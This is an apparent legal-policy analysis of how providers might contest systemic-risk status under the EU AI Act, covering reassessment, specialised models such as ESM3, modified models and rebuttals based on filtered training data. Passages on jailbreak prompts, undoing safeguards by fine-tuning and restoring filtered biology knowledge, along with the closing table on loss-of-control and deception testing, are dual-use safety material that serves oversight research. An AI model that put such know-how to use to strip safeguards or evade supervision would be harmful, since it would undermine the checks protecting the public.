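Suppose a company released one of the world's best models in September 2025. It notified the Commission but filed no rebuttal, because it had no grounds for one. If the frontier keeps advancing at its recent pace of about 14 index points a year, that model will be about 28 points behind it by September 2027.

This company can't use the Act's procedure for reconsidering a model's status, because Article 52(5) allows only providers whose models the Commission has designated under Article 52(4) to request reassessment. Such a provider must wait six months after the designation and give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since then. The Commission must take the request into account but doesn't have to reassess the model. If it does and keeps the designation, the provider can ask again after another six months.

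The reassessment procedure in Article 52(5) does not cover models that got their status from the compute presumption, or models that the Commission designated under Article 52(1) because their providers failed to notify it. The Commission likewise lists only Article 52(5) when it tells providers how to submit reassessment requests.

On the strictest reading, the company cannot have the classification lifted. Article 52(2) allows a rebuttal only with the notification, and Article 52(5) is expressly limited to designated models. If the legislators had wanted a general right to reassessment, they could have left out the words "pursuant to paragraph 4".

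The company could reply that a model loses the status automatically once it falls behind, because high-impact capabilities are judged against the most advanced models. But the presumption depends on training compute, which never decreases, so an overtaken model is still presumed to have those capabilities. A company that simply stopped complying would risk a fine and have to persuade a court that it could contest the presumption outside Article 52(2).

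The provider could also notify the Commission a second time and attach a rebuttal. Article 52 does not forbid this, and the Commission could then compare the model with the most advanced models on the new date. But the event that triggers the duty to notify has already happened, and updating the model would not obviously trigger the duty again, because the Commission treats the updated version as the same model. This route would therefore depend on whether the Commission is willing to consider the filing.

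The best argument for letting a provider contest the status later is equal treatment. A provider can ask for reassessment if the Commission examined its model individually, but not if the model got its status only by passing the compute threshold. The provider of a presumed model did have a chance to rebut at the start, but that was no use to a company whose model was then at the frontier. A court might therefore extend Article 52(5) by analogy, although its explicit reference to paragraph 4 makes this difficult.

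A provider whose rebuttal failed may also be able to seek to reopen the decision. Under general EU administrative law, substantial new facts can justify asking an institution to re-examine a final decision, and the provider could argue that advances in the most capable models are such a fact. This option is not open to a provider that never filed a rebuttal, because it has no rejection decision to reopen.

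The strict reading fits the text best. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to keep its list of models with systemic risk up to date, which suggests that models can leave the list, but this could happen through a successful rebuttal or reassessment. The simplest solution would be for the Commission to raise the compute threshold. The presumption would then no longer apply to an old model below the new threshold, and its provider would not need a rebuttal unless the model actually had high-impact capabilities.

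### Models placed on the market before August 2025

Under Article 111(3), providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. The Commission applies this deadline to a model's entire lifecycle, so if a company released a base model in 2024 and trained a version of it that reasons better in 2026, the 2027 deadline presumably applies to the new version too.

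Section 5.3 of the Commission's guidelines sets no separate date for notifying older models. The Commission expected notification within two weeks of 2 August 2025 only for models that providers planned to place on the market after that date. Its *General FAQ* also applies the duty to notify from that date only to models "to be placed on the EU market". Since notification is one of the Act's obligations, the most natural reading is that providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to notify. One could argue that the two weeks only start on that date, but Article 111(3) requires compliance "by" then, so a cautious provider would notify by then too.

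This gives providers of older models an unexpected advantage, because they can choose when the Commission makes the comparison. If Llama 3.1 405B was on the EU market before August 2025, Meta can notify it as late as summer 2027, three years after its release. By then, the frontier will probably have risen about another nine points from its December 2026 level. A model released a few days after the cut-off date had to be compared with the frontier of 2025.

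Waiting is also risky, because if Meta files in July 2027, it will probably have to meet the systemic-risk duties from 2 August while it waits for an answer. Filing in early 2027 would give the Commission several months to decide before then, and the evidence about Llama 3.1 405B is already strong. A provider with a less clear case has more reason to wait until the most advanced models improve further.

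If the rebuttal fails, the provider may not have to rebuild the old model. The Commission does not require retraining or unlearning for past actions where this is impossible or disproportionately burdensome. The provider must disclose and justify such cases in its copyright policy and its summary of training data.

### Lighter duties for a model that stays classified

Companies that have signed the Code of Practice can reduce some of their duties without leaving the systemic-risk category. The Code has lighter rules for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a safe reference model. The company compares the two models separately for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

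To serve as a safe reference model, a model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report.
- The company knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safety measures. The Code assumes this for the company's own models.
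- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The company then has to show that the other model creates no materially different risk scenario. That model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on benchmarks for both general and risk-specific capabilities. The company may disregard a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk. It must also not know of any other difference, including weaker safety measures, that would materially raise the risk. If it is uncertain, it has to leave a sufficiently wide safety margin.

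| Duty under the Code | Usual rule | "Similarly safe or safer" model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators in the full risk assessment | Required unless the company cannot find qualified ones | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for independent evaluators after release | Required | Not required for that risk |
| Updated report to the AI Office | At least every six months for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions | No six-monthly update if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
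| Public summary of the report | Required where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks | Not required |

The company still has to identify and assess risks, run its own evaluations, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a report on the model. That report must justify using the lighter rules. The company does not need a prior decision from the Commission, so this route is much quicker than a rebuttal.

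The rule suits a large developer whose old model is less capable than its newer one. Once the newer model has passed its full assessment, the developer can use it as the reference. Lower benchmark scores are not enough, because the old model may still be riskier if its protections against misuse are much weaker.

A company with only one large model would probably need another developer's model as its reference. To be presumed under the Code to know enough about that model, the company would need all the information required for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters. Competitors rarely share this information, and an openly downloadable model may still lack the necessary documentation. An untrained model can't qualify, because the company must actually run the benchmarks on it.

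If the reference model loses its status, for instance because new evidence suggests its risks are unacceptable, the company has six months to find another. Otherwise it must complete every part of the assessment it had skipped.

The Code separately exempts a model from its security commitment, which is meant to prevent model theft, if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the downloadable Kimi K3 was about five points behind the best model, or four to five months of progress at the recent pace. A closed model a year behind the frontier would therefore probably qualify for the exemption, even if its provider had no way to contest its systemic-risk status.

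## A specialised model: arguing from narrow abilities

Some developers train large models for one kind of work, such as transcribing speech, generating video or designing proteins. The provider can argue that such a model isn't general-purpose. If that is right, Chapter V doesn't apply and there is no presumption to rebut. Otherwise, the provider can argue that the model, though general-purpose, is far less capable than the most advanced models.

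### When a model is not general-purpose

The European Commission's rule of thumb requires that a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose these outputs because language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because flexible image and video generation can serve many different tasks. The Commission's preliminary approach had a compute figure ten times lower and no criterion for outputs, according to *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird.

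The rule is only indicative, so a model can meet it and be too narrow, or fail it and still be general-purpose. The Commission illustrates this with a series of invented models, each trained with 10^24 FLOP:

| What the model does | Meets the rule of thumb, according to the Commission | General-purpose if it does nothing else well |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes speech | Yes, it generates text | No |
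| Raises the resolution of images | Yes, it generates images | No |
| Generates music from prompts that include lyrics | Yes, sung lyrics count as speech | No |
| Generates sound effects and some incoherent speech | Yes, it generates speech | No |
| Plays chess or video games | No | No |
| Models the weather or physical systems | No | No |

The upscaling example is slightly odd because an upscaling model takes images as input, while the rule mentions only text-to-image generation, but the result is the same either way.

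None of these models reaches 10^25 FLOP, but the reasoning should apply above the threshold too. Article 51(2) presumes high-impact capabilities only for general-purpose models, so a pure transcription model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be outside Chapter V.

Whether a model is general-purpose depends on what it can do, not what the company sells it for. Article 3(63) applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", and in an earlier Q&A the European Commission noted that a model fine-tuned for one task or domain can still be general-purpose. For example, a language model trained on general text but sold only for reviewing contracts is general-purpose if it can also translate, write code and explain chemistry.

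A provider could support its case with a test from the Joint Research Centre's collection of outside studies. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring a model in four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. The test compares the model's results with human performance and combines them into one measure of generality. A transcription model would presumably do badly in most of these areas. But the test has no pass mark, and because the areas come partly from theories of human intelligence, it is unclear how to test a model that works only with proteins.

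A provider can conclude that its model isn't general-purpose without a decision from the Commission, which makes this argument much quicker than a rebuttal. But a provider that is wrong about this is in the same position as any other that fails to notify. A cautious provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could notify anyway, argue that the model isn't general-purpose, and attach a rebuttal in case the Commission disagrees. Article 52 neither provides for nor forbids such a filing.

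### A text-to-video model above the threshold

Suppose a company trains a text-to-video model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The company could hardly deny that the model is general-purpose, because text-to-video is one of the outputs in the Commission's rule. A model that only animates talking faces might fall outside the rule, but not one that can generate video of whatever the user describes.

The company can still argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. Its chances depend on which models the Commission compares it with.

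If the comparison covers all general-purpose models, the company should win easily. Its model can't write code, answer a question about biology or plan a task. It would score zero on the four text benchmarks that Hobbhahn and colleagues use to measure capabilities. In their formula, that gives −5.25, which is below the illustrative cut-off of 0.99. The wording of Article 3(64) supports this comparison, since it refers to "the most advanced general-purpose AI models" without dividing them by type.

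If narrow abilities were enough to rebut the presumption, no model that only makes video could ever have high-impact capabilities, however good it was. The presumption would be wrong for an entire class of models, which fits badly with the word "exceptionally" in Article 52(2). This would also be strange because the Act gives disinformation at scale as an example of a systemic risk, and a leading video model could be more useful for that than many chatbots.

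The alternative is to compare the model only with others that generate video. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation, supports this. As reproduced in SpringLex's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, it refers to high-impact capabilities "for each modality" (type of input or output). This suggests that the legislators thought text, images and video could each have their own frontier. The Annex applies only to Commission decisions, but the Act uses one definition of "high-impact capabilities" throughout.

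If a model is compared only with others of its type, somebody has to decide how narrow a type can be. Almost any model is the best in the world at something narrow, such as making short cartoons. And the best model of a weak type would count as one of "the most advanced" even if it could do very little.

| | Compared with all general-purpose models | Compared with video models |
|---|---|---|
| One of the best video models | Rebuttal probably succeeds | Rebuttal fails |
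| A video model well behind the best | Rebuttal probably succeeds | Rebuttal probably succeeds |

The broad comparison seems the better reading for a rebuttal because it follows the definition, and the Commission can still use Annex XIII to designate a video model that worries it. But no decision or judgment has addressed the point, so the company should file evidence for both comparisons. For video, this could include blind tests in which people choose between clips from different models, and measurements of how well each model follows instructions and how long its clips stay coherent.

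The company can also question how well its compute figure predicts the model's capabilities. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Compute used to learn how video frames follow one another is probably a weaker predictor of reasoning ability than the same amount used on text. This argument helps the company if the Commission compares its model with all general-purpose models, but not if the Commission compares it with video models that used similar amounts of compute.

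### ESM3, a narrow model that may be dangerous

ESM3 is a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of what is known about a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. Researchers can use it to design proteins that don't exist in nature. The three models in the family have 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest for research, while the larger two are available only through an online service with safety filters.

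ESM3's training compute, about 10^24 FLOP, is below the threshold, so there is no presumption to rebut. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that its provider should have the systemic-risk duties anyway. They conclude that the Act doesn't currently regulate the model in a meaningful way.

They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and weaponising it. They cite earlier work which found that easing several steps increases the chance of completing the whole chain, so the danger can rise even if an actor doesn't get help with every step. They add that the Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to public health, and that recital 110 mentions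 lower barriers to developing weapons.

The evidence of danger is thin. Qureshi and colleagues call their ratings subjective and base them on ESM3's documentation, not on experiments. Their chain also combines obtaining materials, finding a laboratory and avoiding detection into a single step, although these may be the hardest parts. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who think current biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk.

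The paper also appears to give the wrong compute figure for the model on which it relies. It states that the smallest version took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens. The usual formula gives a very different result:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

This is about 165 times lower. For the 98-billion-parameter version, the formula gives 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP for one pass through the data, and about 2.4 passes would match the published figure, so that figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version. The smallest version would fall below even the 10^23 FLOP criterion for a general-purpose model unless it was trained on more than 15 passes through the data. The case for regulation based on compute is therefore weakest for the smallest version, which is the easiest to misuse.

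### Whether ESM3 is general-purpose

However dangerous ESM3 may be, the Commission can give it systemic-risk status only if it is a general-purpose model. Qureshi and colleagues think the guidelines are an obstacle to classifying it as one. ESM3 generates proteins, not language, images or video, and the guidelines exclude models that are good only at simulating physical systems.

The obstacle is smaller than they suggest, because the rule of thumb allows exceptions in both directions. A model that generates no language can still be general-purpose if it is general enough. The Commission excludes a music model that sings lyrics because it can do only one kind of task, not because it uses too little language, so that example doesn't support their inference that a model with no human language must also be too narrow.

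There are some good arguments that ESM3 is general-purpose. Recital 98 says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on large amounts of data, "should be considered" to display significant generality, and even the smallest version arguably qualifies. ESM3 can generate sequences, predict structures, find a sequence that fits a given structure, label a protein's function and refine a design in several rounds. Annex XIII also gives biological sequences as an example of model inputs and outputs, which would be odd if no model specialising in them could be general-purpose.

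*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) takes a similarly wide view. Its example is a biology model that solves chemical synthesis equations and generates treatment plans, which it counts as general-purpose because of the model's broad use. But a model that generates treatment plans presumably works with language, so it is closer to a medical chatbot than to ESM3.

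On the other side, all of ESM3's tasks concern proteins, and most amount to filling in missing information about a protein. Someone could divide chess into openings, endgames and puzzles in the same way, but the Commission still treats chess as narrow. Annex XIII's reference to biological sequences could also be about language models that can read and write genetic code.

ESM3 is probably not general-purpose under the Commission's current approach, though a court could reasonably decide otherwise. Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission read "generality" more broadly, designate ESM3 and then revise the guidelines to cover models that do many tasks within one field. They also discuss amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a model that isn't general-purpose, which would be more reliable but much slower. Outside the Act, they suggest adding biological models to the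 EU's list of export-controlled goods, although that would not stop misuse within the EU.

### Designation and the criteria of Annex XIII

If ESM3 is general-purpose, the Commission can designate it under Article 52(4). To decide whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities, it has to consider seven criteria:

| Criterion in Annex XIII | What it would mean for ESM3 |
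|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | 1.4, 7 or 98 billion |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | 771 billion tokens |
| (c) Training compute, or related measures such as cost | About 10^24 FLOP for the largest version, a tenth of the threshold |
| (d) Types of input and output, and the state of the art for each | Protein sequence, structure and function; a leading protein model when it came out in 2024 |
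| (e) Benchmarks, adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | Many protein tasks with little extra training |
| (f) Reach, with high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Unknown |
| (g) Number of registered end users | Unknown |

The Act doesn't weight these criteria, so a model doesn't have to satisfy all of them. ESM3's size and compute are unremarkable, and the case for designation depends mostly on (d). Under (d), comparing ESM3 with other protein models rather than with all general-purpose models works against the provider. ESM3 is nowhere near the most advanced general-purpose model, but it might be the most advanced protein model if newer ones haven't overtaken it since 2024.

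After a designation, the provider would have to assess and mitigate the model's risks, and it could ask for reassessment after six months. Designating the smallest version might have limited practical benefit. Qureshi and colleagues say that a typical measure would be restricting who can use the model, but people have already downloaded copies that nobody can recall.

ESM3 also shows why narrow abilities are poor evidence of safety. It would score zero on the four text benchmarks, as the video model would, even though ESM3 might help someone design a toxin and the video model can't. Narrow abilities limit the number of ways a model can cause harm, but not how severe the harm can be. If a specialised model above the threshold works in biology or cybersecurity, its provider should therefore test what it can do in that field, even if its general scores are very low.

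### Measuring a model's reach

The last two criteria in Annex XIII concern how many people use a model, which the Act calls its reach. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another outside study for the Joint Research Centre, suggests how to measure it.

They count people who interact directly with a model, for example by typing a prompt or sending requests through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model). They exclude people who only read an AI-generated article or see AI-chosen recommendations, because otherwise almost every internet user would count.

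Under their proposal, any company that gives enough people access to general-purpose models would report three figures for each model every month:

- registered users who sent more than a set number of requests through a website or app
- unique internet addresses that did the same without registering
- API users who sent more than a set number of requests

The regulator would then add up the figures from all companies offering the same model. This matters for open models, which many companies can host. One API user may be an app with a million customers, so the count would be far too low without the app's own report. The method counts some people twice, but the effect is expected to be negligible.

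They suggest two thresholds. A company would have to report once it had thousands of users, which they expect would cover hundreds of companies. Reach would count towards a model's systemic risk only when the model had millions of users. They don't propose exact numbers, because nobody will know how many people in the EU use each model until companies start reporting. They also reject download counts and surveys as substitutes, since downloads don't measure use and most people don't know which model their chatbot uses.

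The study doesn't represent the Commission's position, and it leaves open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand such reports. The EU already has a similar system for online services under the Digital Services Act. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August, after OpenAI reported about 159 million monthly users of its search function, above the threshold of 45 million. But the Digital Services Act counts the users of a service, and OpenAI can run several models behind one service.

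Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned about bias. A model that slightly favours one political view does little harm to one user but could shift public opinion if millions use it. They think such harms are less severe than those from frontier capabilities but are almost certainly happening already. In their view, a model doesn't have to be very capable to cause them. Reach therefore matters for a popular video model, whose provider could prove that the model is far behind the frontier and still face designation. Reach is a poor guide to the risk from a model like ESM3, because a single malicious user would be enough to cause serious harm.

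### A company that modifies someone else's model

Many specialised models start as general ones that another company trained. A company that adapts one for medicine or law doesn't normally become its provider. The European Commission treats it as one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indication of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

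A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train it on a further 5.2 trillion tokens. A company that fine-tuned the model on a billion tokens of legal text would use about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than one five-thousandth of that amount. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion.

A company that cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute has to use a fixed figure. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic-risk status, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. These figures can be much stricter than the normal rule. For example, a third of Grok 4's estimated compute is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, some 50 times the fixed figure. A company planning a large modification therefore has good reason to estimate the original compute.

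Under section 3.2.2 of the guidelines, if a company becomes the provider by modifying a model with systemic-risk status, the modified model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The company must notify the European Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. The Commission limits the company's documentation duties to the modification, but the guidelines set no such limit on assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

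The company can attach a rebuttal to its notification, and it has two arguments that the original provider may lack. One is that specialising the model has made it less capable overall. Heavy training on one kind of data can make a model lose other skills, so the company should test the original and modified versions on the same benchmarks. It should also check whether a little further training restores the lost abilities, because if it does, the model is hardly safer. In an extreme case, the modified model might do only one thing well and no longer be general-purpose.

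The other argument is that the original model is out of date. A company that modified Llama 3.1 405B in 2027 would be notifying for the first time, so it could argue that Llama was by then far behind the frontier, provided the modification hadn't closed the gap.

The compute criterion can also miss small but dangerous changes. A company could remove a model's safeguards, or train a biology model on data about pathogens, with a tiny fraction of the original compute. Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that such a change significantly affects systemic risk and makes the company a provider. But the Commission's FAQ says that companies become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute, and a company could reasonably rely on that. The Joint Research Centre's collection includes a proposal to look instead at how much a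 model's behaviour has changed, which would suit these cases better.

Who counts as the modifier can be unclear too. A company that fine-tunes a closed model through an API never holds the model's weights, and the Commission considers control over them an important factor. The original provider may then count as the modifier, even though the customer supplied the data and chose the purpose.

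## A highly capable model said to be harmless: arguing from risk assessments

A provider whose model is among the best in the world can't argue that the model is too weak to present systemic risk, but it can concede the model's capabilities and argue under Article 52(2) that the model still presents no such risk. This argument fits the wording of Article 52(2) better than one based on weak capabilities, but it is much harder to win.

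### Whether high capability settles the matter

On its face, Article 51(1)(a) gives a model systemic-risk status for having high-impact capabilities, whether or not the model is dangerous.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, think this first impression is misleading. If capability were enough, all of the most advanced models would count as systemic risks, even one that could not cause serious harm. They conclude that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, and that a model must also present a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it.

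Recital 111 supports the opposite view. It states that a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities", because such risks "result from particularly high capabilities". The legislators apparently thought capability was good enough evidence of risk. The Commission also writes in its guidelines that high-impact capabilities "determine" whether a model has systemic-risk status.

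Yet the European Commission accepts in paragraph 33 of the guidelines that even among models with high-impact capabilities "there may be cases" without systemic risks. Paragraph 40 deals with providers who argue that their model is harmless "despite having high-impact capabilities", which implies that providers can make that argument.

These texts are consistent if Article 51 determines when a model gets the status and Article 52(2) determines how it can lose that status. "Should be considered" in the recital then describes a starting assumption that a provider can rebut. This seems the best reading because it gives every provision an effect.

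It leads to a different result from Hacker and colleagues' reading when a company has filed no rebuttal. Suppose the Commission wants to fine such a company for ignoring the systemic-risk duties. The company can defend itself by proving that its model was harmless all along if danger is part of the test in Article 51, but it is too late for that defence if danger matters only under Article 52(2).

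### What makes a risk "specific" to the best models

A provider doesn't have to prove that its model is safe in every way. It has to rule out risks that are "specific" to high-impact capabilities, and Hacker and colleagues find three possible meanings of that word. They change what a rebuttal would have to show:

| What has to be specific to the most advanced models | Consequence for a rebuttal |
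|---|---|
| The category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks | Almost any rebuttal succeeds, because older models present the same categories of risk |
| The level of risk | The provider has to show that its model is not significantly more dangerous than weaker ones |
| Nothing, as long as the most advanced models have the capability that causes the risk | The provider also has to rule out harms common to most models, such as false statements and discrimination at scale |

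Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broader definition but conclude that the second meaning prevails. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, which is a matter of degree. In Recital 110, the legislators also take the view that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach".

In an invented example, a weaker model gives attackers a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of carrying out an attack that would kill 1,000 people, so the expected harm is one death a year. If a new model raises the chance to 1 in 100, the expected harm rises to ten deaths a year, and the risk is plausibly systemic. If the new model raises the chance only to 1.1 in 1,000, the risk is still grave but is hardly specific to that model.

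A provider therefore has to compare its model with less advanced ones. It could not argue that its model adds nothing to what criminals can already do with a rival's equally good model, since the rival's model is also among the most advanced. Otherwise, every leading developer could point to the others, and none of their models would count as presenting a systemic risk.

A small customer base doesn't help the provider's case much either. Reach is only one of the ways a risk can qualify as systemic under Article 3(65), and a model with 20 business customers could still help one of them shut down a power grid.

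A provider might also read "Union market" narrowly and argue that damage to elections or fundamental rights is not an economic effect. Hacker and colleagues consider this reading possible but outdated. They point out that Article 3(65) lists harm to fundamental rights among the ways a model can affect the market.

### Why the Commission refuses arguments from mitigations

Hacker and colleagues' example of a capable but harmless model is one with "near-perfect guardrails". Paragraph 40 of the European Commission's guidelines rules out rebutting the presumption on this basis. A provider can't rely on mitigations, whether already in place or only planned, because in the Commission's view the model still poses systemic risks that the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. The provider can use the same measures to meet its duty to mitigate systemic risks under Article 55.

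The main reason for this position is that the duty to mitigate applies only to models with systemic-risk status. If good mitigations could end that status, they would also end the provider's duty to maintain them. A company could install an effective filter, rebut the presumption, and then weaken the filter because it annoyed customers.

Mitigations can also fail in ways that a missing capability can't. Users find prompts that get around refusals, thieves can copy a model without its filters, and anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filters out. A company that files before training starts would also be asking the Commission to trust safeguards that don't exist yet.

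There are decent arguments against the Commission's position. If risk depends on probability, a guardrail that makes harm very unlikely reduces the risk, so it is odd to claim that the model "still poses" the same one. The Commission seems to mean the risk before mitigation, but Article 3(65) doesn't distinguish between risk before and after mitigation. The Commission could also require the provider to notify it again if the safeguards changed, which would partly solve the problem of the weakened filter. Paragraph 40 is only the Commission's interpretation, so a court could disagree.

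A court would probably still side with the Commission on output filters, monitoring and account checks. These are parts of the service around a model, and Article 52(2) requires the lack of systemic risk to result from the model's own characteristics. Refusals are less clear because developers train them into the model's weights. But a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still be capable of explaining it.

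That leaves the provider few ways to rebut the presumption. It needs a model that is as capable as the best in the world but, for a reason built into the model, can't do the dangerous things the others can.

### Filtered training data

The most promising candidate for this argument is a model that was not trained on dangerous material. Suppose a company removes texts about dangerous viruses, toxins and nerve agents from the training data. The finished model writes software and proves theorems as well as its rivals but contains very little information about biological or chemical weapons.

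Filtering looks like a mitigation because the company did it to reduce risk, but the resulting lack of knowledge is naturally seen as a characteristic of the model. The European Commission lists "data curation and processing techniques" among the information that may bear on a model's capabilities, alongside its architecture and size. This gives the company only modest support, because the list concerns rebuttals based on weak capabilities rather than low risk.

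A sensible test is how easily someone could reverse the measure. Switching off an output filter restores the dangerous capability at once. Trained refusals and similar safeguards don't last much longer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo existing techniques with a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer. If a model never had the knowledge, an attacker has to teach it, and experiments are needed to find out how much work that takes.

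O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One group learned from unfiltered data. For the others, the researchers removed documents in up to two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents in the main training set contained fewer than two such terms and stayed in.
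2. A small language model read the flagged documents and judged whether they really concerned dangerous biology.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and made a second version in which the model doesn't see the choices side by side. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

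They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained resistant to relearning it for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

This is a strong result, but the attack was small compared with the original training. It used about 0.06% as many tokens and took around 17 hours on two Nvidia chips. A government or a wealthy criminal group could afford a far larger one.

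### How far filtering lasts

Two newer studies use medicine as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. They report that this slowed their largest models' learning of medicine 7,000-fold, measured in compute, and that filtering works better as models grow.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report less reassuring results in *DETER*. They trained models with up to about a billion parameters after removing the most medical fifth of the data. For some models, they also used what they call suppression, which follows every 50 normal training steps with one that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. They counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to make the model predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

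| Method | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Removing individual tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Removing documents, then "unlearning" after training | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Removing documents, with suppression during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

For the larger model, an attacker could undo document filtering by training on about one novel's worth of text. Suppression raised this to about 20 novels, but training on that much text would still take only less than half a minute on an Nvidia H100 chip at 50% utilisation, by the usual compute formula. Glarou and Jaggi changed some settings for the largest model, so the apparent growth with model size is only approximate.

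These numbers don't necessarily contradict those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose models withstood 305 million tokens, because the two teams measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, but answering a question about a virus takes specific facts. Glarou and Jaggi's results suggest this too, because their suppressed models stayed worse at medical questions than the models that were only filtered, long after both had caught up on predicting text.

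All of these models are also tiny by the Act's standards. O'Brien and colleagues used about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP for each model, less than a four-hundredth of the threshold. Nobody has publicly shown that filtering works the same way for a frontier model.

The bigger problem for a rebuttal is that users can supply the missing knowledge themselves. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract containing the answer. A frontier model can presumably do much more with a document than a 6.9-billion-parameter model can, so a search tool could make up for much of what filtering removed. But the researchers fairly point out that a person with the same search tool could often find the information without the model.

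A technique called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented models from using the supplied documents. But it stopped working when the researchers trained a model further on ordinary Wikipedia text, and none of the defences worked against further training combined with supplied documents.

Filtering should therefore count as a characteristic of the model if the provider can show that the capability is missing and that realistic attempts to restore it fail. Treating all filtering as mitigation would be too strict and give developers less reason to build models that lack dangerous knowledge. But a provider that lets trusted customers connect its filtered model to a restricted database, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, has a weaker case. The connection restores the capability for those customers, and everyone else's safety then depends on access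 controls, which are mitigations rather than characteristics of the model.

Even a perfect biology filter deals with only part of the problem. A developer can't remove the knowledge needed for cyberattacks without removing much of what makes a model good at programming. And there is no obvious set of documents a developer could filter out to keep a model from learning to manipulate people or escape control.

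### What a risk assessment would have to establish

The Code of Practice names four systemic risks that its signatories must always assess. A company can file a rebuttal without having signed the Code, but the Commission would almost certainly expect it to address all four.

| Risk | What the provider would have to show | Useful evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | The model gives no significantly greater help with such weapons than weaker models do | Experts' questions; trials comparing people who have the model with people who don't; attempts to restore filtered knowledge | Researchers often have to test harmless substitutes for the real task |
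| Cyber offence | The model can't find and exploit security flaws at scale, even with good tools | Realistic attack exercises with refusals switched off | The same skills make a model good at ordinary programming |
| Harmful manipulation | The model can't change people's beliefs or behaviour in harmful ways more effectively than weaker models | Long conversations with real or simulated people | A simulated victim may react differently from a person |
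| Loss of control | The model can't act on its own in ways that people can't stop | Long autonomous tasks; tests of deception and of behaviour under weak supervision | Good behaviour in a test doesn't prove good behaviour elsewhere |

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, one of the Joint Research Centre's external studies, Vanschoren (2025) describes cybersecurity testing as fairly mature and testing for manipulation and loss of control as in its early stages. In one manipulation test, OpenAI's MakeMePay, one AI tries to persuade another to transfer money. For loss of control, Vanschoren cites METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete on its own with a 50% success rate.

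That last measure is difficult for a provider making this argument, because a model that matches the best in the world can probably work alone for a long time. The provider can't plausibly deny that ability, so it would have to argue that the model has no tendency to misuse it. But developers train models to be obedient and honest, and the Commission could call that training a mitigation too.

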